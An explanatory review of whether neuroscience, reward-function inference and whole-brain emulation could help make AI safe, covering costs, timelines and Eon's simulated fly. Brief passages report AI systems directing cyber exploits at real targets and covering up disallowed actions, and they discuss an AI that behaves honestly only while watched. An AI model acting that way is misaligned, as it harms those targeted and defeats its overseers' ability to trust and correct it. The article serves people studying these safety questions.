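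Language models have been harder to explain this way, because most of their units respond to several unrelated concepts. Estimates of the share of units that respond to a single concept range from 0 to 35%. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, much as some neuroscientists already did with neural recordings. Researchers can also use these features to steer a model, changing its behaviour by strengthening or weakening part of its internal activity. Anthropic used one such feature to make a version of its model Claude that kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge.

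Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas from neuroscience. Many of the remaining neuroscience methods deal with noisy and partial recordings, a problem that AI researchers don't have. Some of the most powerful methods analyse circuits whose activity loops back on itself, and such circuits have no clear equivalent in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They see more unexplored potential in using AI interpretability to help neuroscientists understand brains and digital twins.

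How much it can help depends on how complete an explanation researchers can get. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A twin of one visual area is much smaller than a large language model, so a full explanation may still be possible. But Shao and colleagues' experiment suggests that a rough explanation will not be enough, and two of the teams best placed to develop the methods now have other priorities.

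### Inferring the brain's rewards

Robust vision might help a self-driving car recognise a child in a snowstorm, but the car would still need a goal that makes it stop. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward, which is set by a rule called the reward function. Mineault and colleagues would like to infer the brain's reward functions and give AI the useful ones, leaving out those behind aggression or power-seeking.

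Unlike the rewards engineers usually write, the brain's rewards cover many separate needs, change over a lifetime, and often shrink as a need is met. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person, but stops being so once they have drunk enough. "NeuroAI for AI safety" suggests that rewards that shrink in this way could prevent some disasters. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. If each additional paperclip were less rewarding, the AI would have less reason to continue.

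One way to infer rewards is through dopamine neurons, many of which appear to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In the standard model this prediction error is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now),

where *r* is the reward, *V* is the total future reward the animal expects from a situation, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Researchers who knew δ and *V* could solve for *r*. Since the errors also drive changes in *V*, a long recording might reveal both. In practice, different dopamine neurons carry different signals, which also vary with the animal's internal state. Researchers could instead trace the circuits that feed these neurons, or use inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain an animal's behaviour.

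### Byrnes's steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes would focus on the circuits that issue rewards. In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, one of the roadmap's authors, explains Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which Byrnes estimates makes up about 96% of the brain, includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts out knowing almost nothing and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution has largely fixed its rules, which produce innate reflexes and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

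This division doesn't explain how innate rules can produce feelings about learned concepts. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, and that shame comes largely from the steering subsystem. But the subsystem's innate rules contain no concept of a scientist or a colleague, and they cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent them.

Byrnes answers that the learning subsystem contains "thought assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone illustrates this with a hypothetical innate rule that triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as in a play fight. Under this rule, a baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo. A thought assessor learns to predict the laugh from the activity of many neurons in the learning subsystem, keeping the connections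 that improve its predictions and weakening the others. As the child learns more about the world, the useful inputs come to include abstract patterns, such as a joke or an awkward silence, which can then trigger laughter too. The laughter in turn trains the learning subsystem to treat some of its own patterns as playful or friendly.

Pride, shame and empathy might develop in the same way. Byrnes would identify the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in a brain-like AI. This approach is appealing because the innate rules should be much simpler than an adult's values, which come from a lifetime of learning. Marblestone suggests looking for these rules by comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

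The drives would not be enough by themselves, though. Mineault and colleagues point out that learned rewards depend heavily on the environment. Human drives operate in a child who grows up weak, dependent and surrounded by other people, and the same drives might have quite different results in an AI that never grew up that way.

### Evidence for the theory

Several findings fit the theory. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive animals to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use many training signals.

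Songbirds show that a brain can compute a reward from something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely its own notes match. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals and it performs the song as learned.

This evidence gives more support to the theory's components than to the theory as a whole, and it doesn't show that thought assessors turn simple drives into human morality. Marblestone calls the account "far from validated in its details", and neither the biology nor the algorithm is fully worked out. He thinks that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, and warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain is steered might not apply to a superintelligent AI.

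### Can brain data identify the right objective?

Researchers often infer what a brain area has learned to do by training networks on different objectives and seeing which one best predicts recordings from that area. But very different objectives can predict the recordings equally well. One study found that a language model trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting English speakers' brain responses to podcasts. Scores for predicting visual brain responses also stayed roughly flat across nine datasets for six years, while AI systems saturated many other benchmarks. The roadmap suggests that the models may be too similar to one another, the scores may not separate them well, or the scores may be too noisy.

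Better experiments could help, and Mineault and colleagues recommend using a wider range of models and images chosen to make those models disagree. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) shows that this can work, since its carefully chosen image changes revealed brain-like sensitivities in adversarially trained models but not in standard ones.

The problem is worse for motives. Someone who returns a lost wallet may care about its owner or may want to look honest, and inverse reinforcement learning cannot distinguish these motives if the person was always being watched. An AI that learned to want to look honest would behave well only while it was watched, a failure that safety researchers especially want to prevent. Byrnes's approach partly avoids this by studying the brain's reward circuits directly, but someone would still have to work out what motives those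 circuits produce after years of learning.

### What if language models are enough?

Byrnes expects that today's language models will not reach general intelligence, and that developers will end up with a more brain-like design that learns continuously and plans using a model of the world. Marblestone concedes that if Byrnes is wrong, the theory has little to offer AI safety. Alignment is also too urgent to wait for brain-like AI. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have already directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

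Some of the research could still be useful for language models, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning and have to decide what to reward. An account of how a simple drive grows into concern for others might suggest something to try. But thought assessors connect innate drives to concepts that a newborn has yet to learn. A language model doesn't have this problem in the same form, because it learns concepts such as friendship and shame from text before anyone starts rewarding its behaviour.

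### Is it easier to steer the model directly?

If a model already represents honesty or sycophancy, engineers can look for the matching pattern in its activity and use it to steer the model. They can see every activation and test the result immediately, without decoding a brain. The roadmap itself describes such steering as surprisingly effective.

Brain research might matter more if an AI's concepts turn out to be very different from ours. Steering can only adjust what the model represents, and a pattern that looks like honesty in tests might instead track what evaluators will accept. A precise account of human values in the brain could provide an independent standard. But engineers would need to translate that account into the model's activity, and this would be harder the more the model's concepts differed from ours. Researchers would therefore have to work out how human values work in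 the brain, then solve much the same problem that makes steering unreliable.

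## Could brain emulation and the other routes arrive in time?

Someone would have to work out how the brain produces concern for others before they could give an AI the same concern. Whole-brain emulation (WBE), which is software that reproduces an entire brain closely enough to behave like it, might avoid that step. A faithful copy of a kind person's brain should also be kind, even if nobody could explain why.

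The Foresight Institute sees WBE as a possible defence against unaligned AI. Its *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) argues that, because AGI may arrive soon, researchers should try to speed up WBE and brain-computer interfaces enough to change the order in which the technologies appear. Software with human values would then already exist when unaligned AGI became possible. Even if humans are safe enough to copy, this plan works only if the copy is faithful and is ready before unaligned AGI is possible.

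### Foresight's workshops and grants

Foresight's 2023 workshop compared timelines for WBE and AGI. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the first WBE roadmap in 2008, chaired it. In May 2024, he and Foresight's chief executive, Allison Duettmann, chaired a meeting of about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders in Berkeley.

Rao (2024) collected workshop participants' estimates in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*. They thought a high-fidelity human emulation would take about 10 years and cost $2–4 billion. A "lo-fi" emulation is a cheaper imitation of a brain or person, learned from behaviour or coarse recordings without a full connectome. They estimated that this would take four years and at least $20 million for a mouse, and seven years and $1–2 billion for a human. Brain-computer interfaces would take more than five years and over $1 billion. The cheapest proposal was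 to build cooperative AI agents from theories of empathy and attention, which would take three years in all, with the initial work costing $1 million. Rao calls these ballpark figures, and the participants did not all agree on them. A 2025 workshop included talks on NeuroAI for safety and on what brain mapping could achieve in five years, according to Foresight Institute.

Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) offered $4.5–5.5 million a year across four areas, one of which was neurotechnology. Even if Foresight spent $5 million a year solely on a lo-fi human emulation, it would need 200 years to reach the lower cost estimate. Actual spending may have been lower. Grantable's *AI for Science & Safety Grants* cites a 2024 tax filing that lists 11 grants totalling $779,000 for the whole organisation, but this figure may leave out grants abroad, since nearly all the listed grants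 went to three US states.

The programme changed in 2026. A fundsforNGOs listing for the round that closed in May gives a total of about $3 million a year. The next call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed in October and offered typical grants of $30,000–100,000, plus office space and computing. Foresight still scores applications on whether they reduce existential risk, but it lists WBE under "AI-first science", which it describes as work that a good AI transition makes possible. This nearly reverses the 2024 argument that WBE would help the transition go well. Rao's report also announced a forthcoming $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse emulation, but the October call does not mention the prize.

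Foresight Institute's grants have so far produced more groundwork than safety results. The institute describes the aims of such projects but reports no effect on the safety of an AI system. It helped pay for a survey of the whole field, according to MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. It also funded Logan Collins, who wants to swell brain tissue and image it with X-rays. By the time of the 2024 workshop, Collins had co-written a preprint comparing methods of whole-brain imaging. Another grantee, Catalin Mitelut, models rodents from their behaviour and plans a kind of Turing test for the models.

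### Three ways to imitate a brain

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey that Foresight co-funded, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

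Biophysically detailed modeling is the only route whose direct goal is emulation in this sense. Researchers would map a connectome, assign each neuron equations for how it responds to its inputs, and run the whole network. Mineault and colleagues think the result might have human-like values, or at least fail in human-like ways. They calculate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 electron microscopes running at the fastest speed reported at the time.

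Researchers build an embodied digital twin from recordings instead of a wiring map. They train a model to predict an animal's next movements and neural activity from the previous ones, then connect it to a virtual body. The twin is hard to test because small errors grow, so even an excellent model will drift away from the real animal, much as a weather forecast does. Mineault and colleagues suggest checking exact predictions over short periods and typical behaviour over long ones. In an "embodied Turing test", a judge would decide whether a virtual beaver acts as beavers do, including in unfamiliar surroundings. The safety argument is that brain data and a body rule out many unsafe forms of intelligence, but Mineault and colleagues say this premise still needs careful examination.

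Lo-fi emulation is the route most likely to arrive in time. It requires the least biology, and at the 2024 workshop Mineault estimated that there may already be nearly enough neural data to train large models of this kind. But there is also the least reason to expect it to have human values. The reason to trust an emulation is that it shares the causes of human behaviour, and a lo-fi copy might share only the behaviour. Like the diary model, it could go wrong in situations its training data did not cover.

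### From worm to human

The table compares four animals. Its figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the survey's project lead. The exact count for the fly comes from *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a page by the investor Nexithon Technologies.

| Animal | Neurons | Relative to the fly | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
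|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 1/460 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 1 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 620,000 | Less than a millionth of the brain | Very small samples |

Computing power is not the main obstacle to brain emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of real-time speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the model had as many neurons as a human brain but was not a copy of one.

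Data for brain emulation is scarce, especially on neural activity. Researchers can take their time mapping the wiring of a dead brain, but they must record activity while the animal is alive, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They recommend learning how wiring predicts activity in small animals, then applying those rules to larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative.

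### Eon Systems' simulated fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account of a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or sugar on the legs, activate the matching sensory neurons.
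2. The activity spreads through a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome.
3. The program reads a few "descending" neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers move the body's 87 joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

Eon had trained those controllers to imitate real flies. Its engineers set the links between brain and body partly by hand and used only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. The visual input had little effect on behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

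Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained a network to translate between them, and the resulting fly walked. A walking body is therefore weak evidence that the brain model inside it is right. Reviewers at the journal eLife agreed with the warning but wanted a comparison with random or shuffled wiring. One also noted that worms and walking flies both rely on rhythmic circuits, so the worm's wiring may have contributed something useful.

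In Eon's simulated fly, the connectome probably helps determine when it grooms or eats, because the model's feeding and grooming circuits had already matched some findings from real flies. The trained controllers produce the movements. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulated fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Supporters of emulation also objected. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded* reports that Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who advises Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

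### Is neuroscience too slow?

Mineault and colleagues accept that neuroscience has so far moved much too slowly to influence AI. They estimated in 2024 that the number of neurons researchers can record doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months.

Newer estimates of how fast neural recording is improving are closer to the slow end. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the survey, reports that the capacity to collect neural data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Zanichelli and colleagues find faster growth since 2008, about a hundredfold in 17 years.

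| Measure | Estimated rate | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode recording (2024 estimate) | Doubles every 5.2 years | 1.9 times |
| Imaging (2024 estimate) | Doubles every 1.6 years | 8.7 times |
| Neural data capacity since the 1980s | 5 times per decade | 2.2 times |
| Recording capacity since 2008 | 100 times in 17 years | 3.9 times |
| AI computing power | Doubles every 6–10 months | 64 to 1,024 times |

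AI capability does not grow in proportion to computing power, and a few well-chosen recordings can be worth more than many poor ones. Still, researchers can now image only a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements per second. Covering all 70 million neurons in the mouse brain 200 times a second would give 14 billion, or 700 times as many. Reaching that level would take about 15 years if imaging improves at the fast rate and about 40 years if it improves fivefold per decade.

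OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). At a rate of fivefold per decade, neural data capacity would grow by about 22% between December 2026 and March 2028, while AI computing power would grow roughly three- to sixfold. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or similar small animal in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, though he thinks the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Even his earliest date for a fly falls after OpenAI's target. The first human emulation he envisions would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without anyone's memories or personality, which weakens the hope of copying a person already known to be trustworthy. Schons took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but AI is moving so fast that he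 is now less sure emulation will help.

### What could close the gap?

The most promising reply is that AI speeds up neuroscience too. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome could take 17 years and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing of neurons would cost $7–21 billion. Google's PATHFINDER program has since cut this human work about 80-fold. Schons estimates that the whole map would take five years and cost about $100 million, given PATHFINDER, better microscopy and protein labels that give each neuron its own colour. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that other researchers estimate 10 to 15 years.

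Schons doubts that AI will shorten every step as much, since people still have to handle tissue and wait for chemical reactions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical 2026 memo on LessWrong, considers what would happen if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the research. Its author, who made many of the estimates with the AI model Claude, thinks a human emulation would still take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Relying on AGI would therefore speed up the research, but it would mean giving up on building human-derived software first.

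Researchers could also choose routes that need no emulation, and Mineault and colleagues recommend pursuing several in parallel. Researchers can already fine-tune models on brain data or borrow neuroscience methods for interpretability. These routes could arrive in time, but they also have to make AI safer, and fine-tuning on brain data has not yet clearly done so. Even if someone had funded a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse brain at the May 2024 workshop, the four-year estimate would put its completion in May 2028, two months after OpenAI's target. It would also be of little use for teaching an AI about human morality.

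Mineault and colleagues add that better recordings and brain models would help medicine even if they did little for AI safety. Schons hopes researchers could test some mental-health treatments on a digital brain first. These medical benefits are a good reason to fund neuroscience, but they don't help an AI safety funder choose between brain research and a more direct project.

### Would a slowdown give emulation enough time?

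The memo's author thinks emulation could matter mainly if governments agreed to a global moratorium on more advanced AI. Without one, emulations would have to compete with AI while being very expensive to run. The memo estimates that one human emulation would use about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, a mind that thinks at one to five times human speed would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a skilled professional.

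The memo also asks what early investment would achieve. Suppose a moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and an emulation takes *T* months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those Δ months. The probability of that is roughly

*h*Δe^(−*hT*),

which is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months of a 12-month project. The best case is then 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The author also gives only a 1% chance that emulations turn out to be useful and the world agrees to a moratorium, which brings the total below one in 10,000.

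These inputs are guesses, and the 12-month figure depends on AGI already existing and doing most of the work. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, human researchers would have to finish the work, and early investment would save much more time. But by Schons's estimate, the moratorium would have to last for decades.

### Could emulation research speed up unsafe AI?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the push for WBE could backfire. Partial knowledge of the brain might let developers build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a human mind. Such AI could arrive before any faithful emulation and lack the human values that made emulation attractive. Even if emulation came first, people would later face a second dangerous transition, to fully artificial superintelligence. Participants at Foresight's 2024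 workshop recognised a similar danger, and Rao lists faster development of unaligned AGI among the risks of research on brain-like AI.

The memo's author estimates that $100 million for WBE would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. That estimate is reassuring as long as language models remain the main route to AGI. If Steven Byrnes is right that developers will eventually need a more brain-like design, a single discovery about how brains learn could matter far more than an estimate based on neuroscience's average contribution implies.

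Investors have already noticed that companies might be able to copy useful circuits from nature instead of paying to train them. Nexithon Technologies presents Eon's fly as a sign of this and concludes that "the map is the moat". The fly is poor evidence for this because Eon used trained controllers, but the idea could still attract money to brain mapping for reasons unrelated to safety.

Researchers could try to limit the danger by sharing wiring maps while keeping discoveries about learning private, but an emulation needs those discoveries too. According to the memo, a copy of a brain whose connections never change might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.
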